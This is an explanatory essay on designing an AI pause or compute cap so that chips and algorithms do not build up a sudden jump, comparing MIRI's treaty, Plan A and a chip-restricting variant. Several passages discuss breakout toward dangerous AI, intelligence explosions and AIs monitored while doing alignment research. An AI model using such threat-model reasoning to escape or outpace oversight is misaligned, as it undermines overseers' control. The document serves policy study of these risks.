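# How to design an AI pause or compute cap that does not store up a later jump

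## Overhang and how a pause creates it

An AI pause is a halt, by law or treaty, on training AI models more capable than existing ones. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation anyone may use to train a model, or on the computing hardware anyone may own. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for an industrywide slowdown. One worry about such proposals is that chips, methods and money may accumulate during a pause, and that AI could then advance faster once it ends than it would have without one. The size of that jump depends on which activities the pause lets continue.

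### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the data. It takes chips, algorithms and money. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician interviewed by Nautilus, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform. A frontier training run is one at or beyond the scale of the most capable current models.

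"Algorithms" here covers everything from the design of the model to the training procedure. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. All of this takes money, most of which goes on computing, according to an Epoch AI analysis by Emberson and Edelman that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites.

Inference is running a finished model to get answers. Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run. But serving millions of customers takes a great many chips, and today they are largely the same chips used for training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats a lab's computing as one pool divided among serving customers,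 making models more capable and making them safer. A company can buy a chip to answer questions during a pause and train with it afterwards.

Most pause proposals stop training and leave inference alone. Participants in a 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* agreed on little, but they roughly agreed that governments would ban models above some size, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses would stay legal or be regulated. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also separates inference on existing models from large-scale training. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* could work by making companies spend all their compute on inference.

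During a pause, people could go on using today's models exactly as they do now, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that he expected no "material slowdown" in growth from a pause (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). That would be good for the economy, but it would also start to create an overhang, because a healthy AI business keeps buying chips.

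### What accumulates

Overhang is the amount by which AI capability could rise quickly once a restriction ends, because inputs accumulated while it was in force. The part that comes from more or better chips is hardware overhang. The part that comes from methods needing less computation for the same result is algorithmic overhang. The two multiply, and the usual way to combine them is effective compute:

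effective compute = computation used (FLOP) × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose a lab could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP last year and has since found methods three times as efficient. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP now achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP last year. If the lab also has four times as many chips and runs them for as long as before, it can do a run equivalent to 12 × 10²⁶ FLOP with last year's methods.

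During a halt on training alone, at least five things can build up:

- More chips. Factories keep shipping them and data centres keep opening, since customers still want answers.
- Better chips. Each generation does more work than the last. Researchers therefore often count hardware in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, so that a count of capacity picks up quality as well as number.
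- Cheaper training methods. Researchers can look for these on small models, which most pauses would leave legal.
- Unspent money. A company that cannot spend on a larger training run can save the cash, or borrow against the promise of a larger run later.
- New uses of existing models. Firms can build software, robots and work routines around today's models with no new training at all, and a stronger model could slot into them on the day it arrives.

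The last item, better use of an old model, complicates the definition a little because this progress happens openly during the pause, and society can adjust to it as it comes. It adds to the later jump only so far as it helps developers build the next model. Existing models also contribute to the other items on the list by bringing in revenue, generating data for later training, and helping with research.

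### Does progress catch up?

Accumulated inputs do not necessarily cause a jump. In AI Impacts' essay, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly (or somebody evades it) and progress can then largely return to where it would have been without the restriction. He sets out two simple models of what happens when a lab starts again.

In one model, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of length *t* delays everything by *t*. Five years after a five-year pause ends, capability is where it would have been five years earlier without the pause, and there is no overhang to speak of. In the other model, the capability a lab could reach keeps rising during the pause, and the lab catches up to it as soon as the law allows. Five years of progress then arrive more or less at once. A lab that was ahead before the pause loses its lead in the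 first model, but may lose nothing in the second because it can catch up.

Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere in between, but does not know where. He asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if a training run of the same size had been done in 2018 with the know-how of the time. A small difference would mean that compute matters most and catching up is easy, while a large one would mean that labs need the intervening years. He leans somewhat toward a large difference, because a lab would do better with a 10²⁸ FLOP run if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. AI progress also brings revenue, investment, talent and better research tools, which lead to further progress, and a pause would weaken all of them.

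Gan's model of a race between two countries allows a calculation for one case between the extremes. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing, so four times the chips give twice the pace. At full speed, the leading lab in his model needs 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a five-year pause comes at the start of that stretch while computing capacity keeps doubling, the lab restarts with 1,024 times the computing and 32 times its old pace. By Gan's equation, it then covers the whole distance in about one month. Gan does not work through this case himself, but the figure follows from his assumptions. The lab still finishes 43 months later than it would have without the pause, but everyone else has about one month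 to watch and react instead of 18.

The one month is not a realistic estimate, because the equation includes no minimum time for a training run, and Astra's training alone took longer than a month. But the calculation does show that a pause can delay AI by years and still make the dangerous part much faster.

Stein-Perlman thinks faster progress is worse because time is most valuable when models are close to dangerous, when safety researchers can study the real thing and governments can see what they are dealing with. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) complicates this with a model in which catching up reduces exposure, roughly the time spent at each level of capability weighted by how dangerous that level is. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 of exposure while the lab waits with a fairly harmless model, then reduces it by 0.201 because a lab with more chips moves faster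 through the dangerous levels. This result depends on danger rising no more than in proportion to speed. If going twice as fast more than doubles the danger per month, catching up can add risk, which is the precise form of the overhang worry. This pessimistic assumption seems more plausible, because a safety test or a new law takes a certain number of weeks however fast the models improve, so fast enough progress leaves too little time for them. The paper notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both warned in 2026 about computing power that accumulates during a pause.

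### What happened with other technologies

If pauses tend to store up jumps, history should contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search for them and gives the answer "No" in the summary at the top.

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them tracking cost and output over time, and from its own 21 case studies of technological progress. It looked for a clear upward trend that stopped because of an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and then grew quickly back to the old trend, driven by inputs that had improved in the meantime.

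The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to the war, and apart from a record in 1947 there was little progress until 1963. Engines kept improving during that time because air forces wanted them, but private buyers could not readily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record, and two years of extremely rapid progress followed. The record still did not quite return to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, and then it stalled again. Very few people were trying to break it, and with more money in the sport, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

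In other promising graphs, the slowdown and recovery came from the technology itself. The capacity of optical cables paused and then shot back to trend because one new generation of cable needed three changes at once, where most had needed one. Particle accelerators slowed whenever a design neared its limits and sped up when a new design came in. Prohibition in the United States was an actual ban, lasting from 1920 to 1933, and industry in general improved a good deal in those years. AI Impacts found no usable data on the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban, but people drank less after it than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

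AI Impacts offers some reasons why jumps are so rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists halted all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Bans also reduce enthusiasm, so investors leave quickly, while talented people leave slowly and are slow to return. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its key input, the ban slows improvement in that input too. AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than leap ahead, though overhang is still plausible enough to consider.

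A reader of AI Impacts replied that in most technologies the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, so a pause stops the work that limits progress. In AI the bottleneck might be computation, which would keep getting cheaper with or without a pause on frontier models.

The reply is a good one, and it is stronger if the pause halts only training. AI Impacts considered a ban on all progress in AI capabilities and reasoned that chipmakers would lose much of their market. If inference stayed legal, they would keep a very large market. AI chips would then be in roughly the position of jet engines after 1939, with strong demand from customers the stoppage does not affect, and that is the only case in the search where something like a jump followed. The argument about enthusiasm holds up better. The Los Angeles Times reported that on the Monday after Amodei's essay, mere talk of a slowdown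 took 3% off Nvidia's share price and 6% off Intel's. Bans rarely end cleanly, which is a reason to expect that nobody will release the overhang, but this does not show that none has built up. It offers little reassurance to a designer who wants the pause to end some day, or who fears a breakout, in which one party openly or secretly tries to resume forbidden development before the others can respond.

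### A five-year halt in numbers

Suppose governments stop all frontier training for five years and restrict nothing else. Chip capacity quadruples each year, based on Gan's assumption that it doubles every six months. Algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a round figure because researchers' estimates differ considerably. Both start at 1 on the day the halt begins.

| Years into the halt | Chip capacity | Algorithmic efficiency | Potential effective compute |
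|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 1,728 |
| 4 | 256 | 81 | 20,736 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 243 | 248,832 |

By the end of the halt, potential effective compute has grown by a factor of about 249,000. Models would otherwise have gained this growth gradually, by a factor of 12 each year. Instead, the full increase becomes available as soon as the halt ends.

This figure is an illustrative upper bound, because no single training run could use all of that compute. The world's chips belong to many companies in several countries and sit in separate data centres, and most would be busy with paying customers. The growth may also not last. If the 100,000 chips behind Astra grew in step with the total, they would become the equivalent of more than 100 million, which somebody would have to build, power and pay for. Some improvements in algorithms appear or help only at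 large scale, as AI Impacts notes, and a halt rules out work at that scale. Still, a much smaller increase would matter. A lab that could use one hundredth of the full amount would have nearly 2,500 times the effective compute of the last run before the halt, or about three years of growth in a single step.

A designer could hold either chips or algorithms fixed during the pause, but neither alone comes close to removing the jump. Over the five years, holding chips fixed leaves a factor of 243, and holding algorithms fixed leaves 1,024. The designer can also control unpausing, which means lifting the pause at once, in steps or when certain conditions are met.

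Three detailed designs use these levers differently. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of AI takeover, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The proposed treaty would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

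The AI Futures Project released Plan A in July 2026. In Gan's summary of the plan, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, proposed a "hardwired pause", which they describe in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can practically train new frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones.

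## Whether to pause early or late

MIRI would stop frontier training at once, while Plan A would let development continue at a slower pace until 2035. The two proposals differ on what a pause should achieve and on whether governments could still impose one a decade from now.

### The case for waiting

The argument for a late pause developed in the 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Astral Codex Ten calls the proposal a "surgical pause". If the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West can stop for just under two years, work on safety with the best models anyone has, and still finish first. Pausing for those two years at the level of GPT-4 would have used up the West's lead on studying a model that could do little harm.

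Much of this case rests on safety researchers' need for capable models to test. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argued that this research depends on trying a fix, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, and that a halt would confine it to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose called the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 a kind of accidental pause. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and in Belrose's view the theories they produced were of little use at best. Belrose opposed a pause at any date, but this objection applies most strongly to an early one.

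The objection is somewhat weaker now, because a pause today would stop at Astra and its rivals, which are far stronger than the models Belrose had in mind. Even in 2023, some people thought GPT-4 was capable enough for useful alignment research. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written in the week of the open letter, called that time a golden age for alignment work and expected a lot of progress from five years with existing models. But it also argued that the most important time to pause is when the next model could make humans obsolete, and that stopping earlier is mostly useful as preparation for that pause.

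Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a newer reason to wait, though he does not argue for a particular date. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so he wants AI systems to do much of the work, which requires models good enough to do it. He also doubts that governments could sustain a worldwide pause for decades, because they cannot easily check that other countries have stopped improving their algorithms. If a pause can last only a few years, it makes sense to pause when alignment research can go fastest.

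Carlsmith also discusses a calculation by Nick Bostrom that favours short pauses and counts only the interests of people now alive. Safe superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, so people who die during a delay lose a great deal. Bostrom would therefore accept at most a few years of delay, beginning once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations, so he is more willing to delay. He puts an individual's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at about 0.1%. Delay is then worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. The timing therefore depends on how quickly research reduces the risk, and on whether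 stronger models speed that up.

The timing of a pause is also a political question. Katja Grace, in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), lists and then rejects the reasons people give for waiting. One is that advocates have limited "pausing credit", perhaps enough for a few months, and should not use it on harmless models. Another is that the public may turn against AI safety in general if a pause is costly and no danger appears. Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), thinks pause advocates are mistaken about the politics even if they are right about the risks.

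An early pause can also erase the leading lab's lead. Planned Obsolescence noted that most labs in 2023 could not have trained anything larger than GPT-4 within six months, so the proposed moratorium might have bound only OpenAI while its competitors caught up. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, thought this would make the later stages more dangerous, because a lab with rivals close behind cannot slow down when it matters without losing its lead. He also worried that people would extend a ban on large training runs for fear of a jump, which would make the jump larger, and that a war might then lead a government to lift the ban overnight.

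The starting date of a pause could also affect the size of the overhang. Belrose calculated that if the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, AI systems will run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Those figures leave out growth in the number of chips and all progress in algorithms, which the growth rates in the five-year example include. At those rates, if the world will restart training eight years from now whatever happens, and governments halt training today and restrict nothing else, potential effective compute grows by a factor of about 430 million during the eight-year halt. If they wait three years, the halt lasts five years and the factor is about 249,000, so stopping three years sooner makes the potential jump 1,728 times as large.

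Nobody could build that many chips, and stopping early looks worst when the pause halts only training. A pause that also froze chip production and efficiency research would store up little of a later jump, whenever it began. So the overhang argument counts against pausing early only if the designer cannot or will not freeze those inputs too.

### What a chip shortage implies

Some defenders of an early pause argue that the inputs would not pile up. They cite the chip shortage of 2023, when chipmakers could not fill their orders, as evidence that manufacturers were investing cautiously even in a boom. If the law then stopped their largest customers from training bigger models, the defenders argue, chipmakers would invest even less. Firms that build data centres would also invest less, and fewer people would go into AI research. A lab that restarted after the pause would have less of every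 input than it would have had without the pause, so it could not leap ahead.

But the same shortage can support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps factories were already making chips as fast as they could, and physical limits determined how quickly they could expand. In that case a ban on large training runs would shorten the queue for chips without reducing the number made. The ban also wouldn't affect demand for chips for video games, robotics and inference.

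One version of this reply rests on an estimate of how much a three-year pause would store up. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, multiply capacity by 64. Algorithms improve at least as fast as chips, which gives another 64. Companies that are willing to double their spending each year add a factor of 8. Together, these factors would make the first training run after the pause about 32,000 times as large as the last one before it. Three generations in three years is a generous assumption, and the figure for algorithms is little more than a guess.

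For the first few years, the reply seems to fit how a shortage works. When supply limits output, demand has to fall a long way before output falls too.

The original argument is somewhat stronger for a longer halt, because companies decide whether to build new factories based on the sales they expect years later. Those sales depend on how much inference customers will want.

The defenders have a better point about speed. An overhang leaves safety researchers with less time only if labs use it up faster than they would otherwise have made the same progress. If the last stretch before superintelligence would take only two years without an overhang, labs would have to use up the overhang within months to do much harm. Gan's assumptions imply that they would take one month, which would be fast enough but is not a realistic estimate.

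### The case for stopping early

In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate) looks at what governments lose by waiting (Barnett, 2026). He asks which developments would leave them unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He assumes a regime like the one in MIRI's treaty, which bans training runs above a certain size and gathers chips into monitored data centres.

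Inspectors could find chips fairly easily today, because relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power and a small number of factories make virtually all the best chips. But chips are spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales. Even if most remain easy to find, a rogue needs only enough untracked chips for one large training run.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. If this continued for long enough, a single consumer graphics chip might be able to train a dangerous model, and limits on computing would no longer work.

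At the growth rates in the five-year example, a three-year wait would mean that a dangerous training run needs one twenty-seventh of the chips, and that the world has 64 times as much chip capacity to hide them in. A rogue who must divert 1% of the world's capacity today would then need only about one part in 173,000. That reduction is the same factor of 1,728 as before, because both figures come from three years of growth in effective compute, so waiting makes cheating easier by as much as it shrinks the eventual jump.

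The level at which the leaders stop also matters, because others can catch up to it. If the leaders stopped early, a rogue would at least catch up to a weaker model. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At the top of Barnett's range, where the compute needed falls by a factor of 60 a year, they would take about seven months and a little over a year. Algorithmic progress would probably slow if fewer people worked on it, although AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

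Governments that pause before a dangerous model exists don't need to monitor inference. If they pause later, they have to watch every machine that could run the model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Ordering the owner to delete the model would not remove the need for this monitoring, because training leaves many copies of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These files are also small, at only about a terabyte for the top openly available models. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

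Carlsmith adds a different reason to pause early. AI may be giving more people the means to cause a biological catastrophe, faster than defences improve. If so, living through a pause would be more dangerous with strong models in circulation than with weak ones.

### Breakout time

Another argument for a low threshold draws on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb so that there would be enough time to notice a breakout and respond. A designer could likewise set the AI limit low enough that a skilled, well-resourced team would still need a certain amount of time, called the breakout time, to reach gravely dangerous capabilities.

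AI models help researchers build better models, and they help more as they improve, whereas enriched uranium does not help anyone enrich more uranium. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous AI should therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model could be safe in itself and still be too advanced to permit, because a rogue actor starting from it could build dangerous AI before anyone noticed.

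Advocates of this approach suggest a target breakout time of two to three years. Because their estimates will be rough, they would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. They would also trade model strength against chips, since a pause with a stronger model might have the same breakout time as a pause with a weaker model and twice the limit on each owner's chips. If somebody leaked a better training method, the overseers could lower the chip limit.

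Some of these advocates think AI that fully automates its own improvement is only one or two years away. If they are right, a breakout time of two to three years already rules out the newest models, and governments would have to order companies to delete them. Deletion would be hard to prove, and the order would not affect models that anyone can download, which are perhaps six to eight months behind the newest ones.

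The argument's other weakness is that nobody can measure how far a model is from a dangerous successor, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium. The argument is a good reason to leave a margin, but a much less reliable guide to how large that margin should be.

### What governments could not undo

Barnett lists 15 developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

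| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and greater use of inference to improve results; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
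| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett gives no scoring method, so these ratings are his own judgement, supported by short arguments. Some are open to dispute. For example, he says widespread proliferation of chips might be effectively irreversible, but rates losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse. He thinks governments could more easily deal with chips in hidden facilities, given enough political support. He also admits that there are no clear points of no return, and people may recognise one only after passing it.

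The top row is the most convincing. Governments cannot make researchers forget a published method or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but they can change their minds about inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union did so when they agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop monitoring technology, require labs to report on capabilities, and begin diplomacy, but he does not conclude that they must halt AI now. These steps would help with the chip problems in the middle row but do much less about the top row, because algorithms and models would keep improving during the preparations. Preparing early therefore makes a late pause more feasible, but does not make it safe to wait indefinitely.

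### Stopping at human level

Under a late pause, governments would have to stop AI development when AI is most valuable. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, expects intense pressure from companies to continue then. He also thinks that AI able to speed up safety research would speed up capabilities research even more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Secret research would be much harder to catch if one person in a garage could do work that once took a team of PhDs. He allows that mass job losses might anger the public enough to outweigh these obstacles.

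Grace rejects the idea that credit for pausing is limited. She thinks one pause would make the next easier, because governments would have built the machinery and people would have seen that it can work. She also doubts that anyone can stop at a precisely chosen moment. Readers of her essay disagreed about both points. One was unsure that Covid had left countries better prepared for another pandemic, given how the politics turned out. Another took recent US controls on the AI model Fable as a sign that the government could stop domestic labs quickly, but expected an arrangement with China to take longer. That seems right, and it means that even a government that wants to pause late has to start negotiating with China well before then.

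Plan A tries to deal with this by slowing down well before it stops. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030, and Larsen, a supporter of the plan, told Axios that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year. The plan delays the full pause because it needs capable AI workers. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers would first build AIs that match top experts and are honest and cooperative, though not yet guaranteed to behave well in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs would then do alignment research while other AIs monitored them. If they failed to solve alignment, the pause could continue indefinitely.

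MIRI's early date fits a different use of the pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows for a delay of decades. Carlsmith notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leading figures at MIRI, would use a pause to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment. That work does not need stronger AI models, but Carlsmith expects the biological routes to take more than a decade. MIRI's restrictions on chips and research matter a great deal over a halt that long.

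Plan A's threshold has the opposite weakness. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubts that millions of AIs at the level of top human experts could work for years without producing superintelligence. The breakout argument implies that such a pause would leave very little time to catch a violation, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that there would be even less time because the plan lets computing power grow. Rodriguez and Cox report that even the people who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

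### What a designer has to believe

Choosing a late pause means assuming that safety research needs much stronger models than today's, and that those models can be trusted to help. It also means assuming that governments will recognise the right moment, be able to pause despite the money at stake, and still be able to find enough of the chips. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the pause may come too late or not hold.

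A designer who chooses an early pause has to believe that today's models are good enough for useful safety work, or that the work does not depend on them. Governments have to be willing to act before the danger is obvious and to keep the pause going for as long as the work takes. They also have to restrain chips and algorithms, not just training, or starting early will mostly make the later jump larger.

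Governments would have to do more now to pause early, but to pause late they would have to do more at a moment nobody can identify in advance. If they pause three years too soon, they lose three years of AI's benefits and may face a larger jump later, but they can still change course. If they pause three months too late, a dangerous model may already exist in copies that nobody can find. This favours pausing early if the designer can also control what accumulates during the pause, starting with computing power.

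## Whether to let computing power grow during the pause

Governments that cannot freeze both chips and algorithms must either restrict algorithms and let data centres expand, or restrict chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Plan A proposes the first. Some critics, including people who like most of the plan, would choose the second because they fear how the extra chips could be used if the deal collapsed.

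### Plan A's timeline

AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and then stop all AI development while they secure their models against theft. Development resumes in January 2030, though the project's *Plan A* research agenda says the two countries could wait longer if they did not yet trust their security. AI then improves slowly until 2035, when the five-year pause begins, with AI at the level of top human experts.

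Under the plan, data centres keep expanding throughout the pause. Forethought quotes figures from the plan in which the stock of computing power multiplies by about 5 each year from 2030 to 2033, then by 1.3 to 2 each year until 2040. Governments control the growth through cap and trade, limiting the total and letting companies trade permits to build.

The plan is much stricter about software. The countries in the deal form a Consortium, which pushes companies to get most of their improvement from compute. Companies may look for better algorithms, but they must publish what they find, and the Consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. According to a comment under AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has accepted that publication won't be enough and that most of the slowing has to come from regulation.

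Another reader there doubted that regulators could do it. In the reader's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, and they write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time its officials have talked to their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and America have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic dispute over a slightly more pleasant chatbot. The reader guessed that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by at most half.

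The story is invented, but a real regulator would also have to judge each new method before anyone knows how much it matters. Even AI Futures Project lists as an open question how far limits on large experiments would slow software progress. It says that if they don't slow it much, governments may need another measure, such as limiting compute overall.

### Why allow more compute at all?

The plan is meant to make AI progress come from something governments can measure. Chips are physical objects, and officials can compare any two by the number of operations they perform per second, whereas algorithms are information, which spreads. If AI improves mainly because companies have more chips, governments can speed up or slow down progress by issuing more or fewer permits.

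More compute may also make AI safer to develop. A very large model can reason in ordinary text, which people can read and check. A smaller model that reaches the same ability through cleverer methods may reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people can't read. Forethought's essay criticises Plan A's chips at length, but calls this benefit a big deal. The many AIs doing alignment research under Plan A would also need chips to run on.

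The third reason is economic. In the scenario, AI produces explosive growth and the American government pays its citizens a fast-rising dividend. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that an agreement to shut everything down would be unstable, so the deal has to allow continued progress and give people something in return.

That argument depends on the growth forecast. AI Futures Project says mainstream economists expect growth to continue at about 3% a year, and describes its own economic model as relatively scrappy. If the economists are right, the extra chips would generate much less public support than they do in the scenario. The argument about measurement doesn't depend on the forecast, but it supports restricting chips as much as permitting them.

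### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson made the main objection to building more chips under Plan A in the Forethought essay. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI researchers, so progress keeps accelerating. Plan A holds back software at the point where this explosion could begin, while the world builds far more of the chips the explosion would run on.

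Davidson's arithmetic goes like this:

1. Computing grows fivefold a year for three years, which comes to about 125 times by the start of 2033. He rounds this to 100.
2. One more year at that rate and six years at about 1.6 times a year give another factor of about 80, which he also rounds to 100. By 2040 the world has about 10,000 times the computing it had in 2030.
3. Each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster.
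4. A hundredfold rise is two tenfold rises, so if the deal collapses in 2033 the explosion goes 25 times faster. By 2040 there have been four, which makes it 625 times faster.

An explosion that would have taken a year therefore takes about two weeks in 2033, and about 14 hours in 2040.

The multiplication is right, but the third step is a judgement, and small changes to it change the result a lot. The AI Futures Project's current best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute would make the explosion 6 times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, which would make the explosion about 3.2 times slower.

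| Speed-up per tenfold rise in compute | A one-year explosion, if the deal collapses in 2033 | If it collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (Gan's assumption) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 3.5 (low end of AI Futures Project's range) | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson's figure) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 (AI Futures Project's best guess) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 (high end of its range) | 6 days | 2 hours |

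The figures in the last column are hard to believe. AI Futures Project estimated what happens when researchers lose chips. Davidson applies that estimate to researchers gaining chips, and assumes it still holds after compute has grown 10,000-fold. Some research also takes a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week, more chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but they don't make any of them finish sooner. To make a year of progress in a day, a lab would have to get around every such delay on its first attempt.

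The calculation also assumes that one project owns all the world's chips. In the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power, down from 80% before the deal. An American breakout would then have about 4,400 times the computing power the country had before the deal. By Davidson's rule, that makes the explosion about 350 times faster, which is still enough to shorten a year to roughly a day.

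The sum also leaves out other things that would make a collapse worse. Companies will have published years of algorithms that the Consortium forbade them to use, and a country that broke the deal could start using them all at once. More companies and countries would also own enough chips to race, and Davidson worries that each might do so for fear that another would.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson grants that if an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster does little extra harm. But if the world has too few chips for an explosion, and the risk of extinction is 10%, Plan A could supply the missing chips and create a new danger.

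I would drop the claim about a single day. The objection holds without it, because even in the most cautious row of the table, governments in 2033 would have five weeks to respond to something that would otherwise have taken a year.

### What the plan's authors reply

Davidson raised the problem with the Plan A team while they were still drafting the plan. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists his criticism among the constructive ones. The plan's main safeguard is the threat that each country could destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat.

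In its research agenda, AI Futures Project describes a version of Plan A that limits AI mainly by limiting compute instead of algorithms. It says this version would address the buildup of computing power that could fuel a later jump, and would be easier to enforce. It does not adopt this version, but wants somebody to work it out in as much detail as the original.

### Plan A*

A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement had already named this variant "Plan A*". It keeps many of Plan A's other measures, but governments heavily restrict the supply of compute and accept that algorithms will keep improving, but more slowly. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years on its own in many possible futures. Another commenter ranked it among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

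AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion 6 times slower. As a rough guide, stretching a one-year explosion to 15 years would then require cutting compute by a factor of about 32, and stretching it to 30 years would require a factor of about 79. An early freeze could achieve this without destroying almost every chip. If the world's chips would otherwise have quadrupled every year, as in the five-year example, a freeze would leave compute that far below where it would have been after about two and a half to three years.

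Plan A* works best if algorithmic progress depends on compute, because restricting chips then slows both. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives some support for this. It models the length of task that AI systems can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019. In the model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute. This suggests that limits on chips would slow ordinary progress. But the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which is what Davidson fears, so it cannot show that the limits would still work once AI systems did the research themselves.

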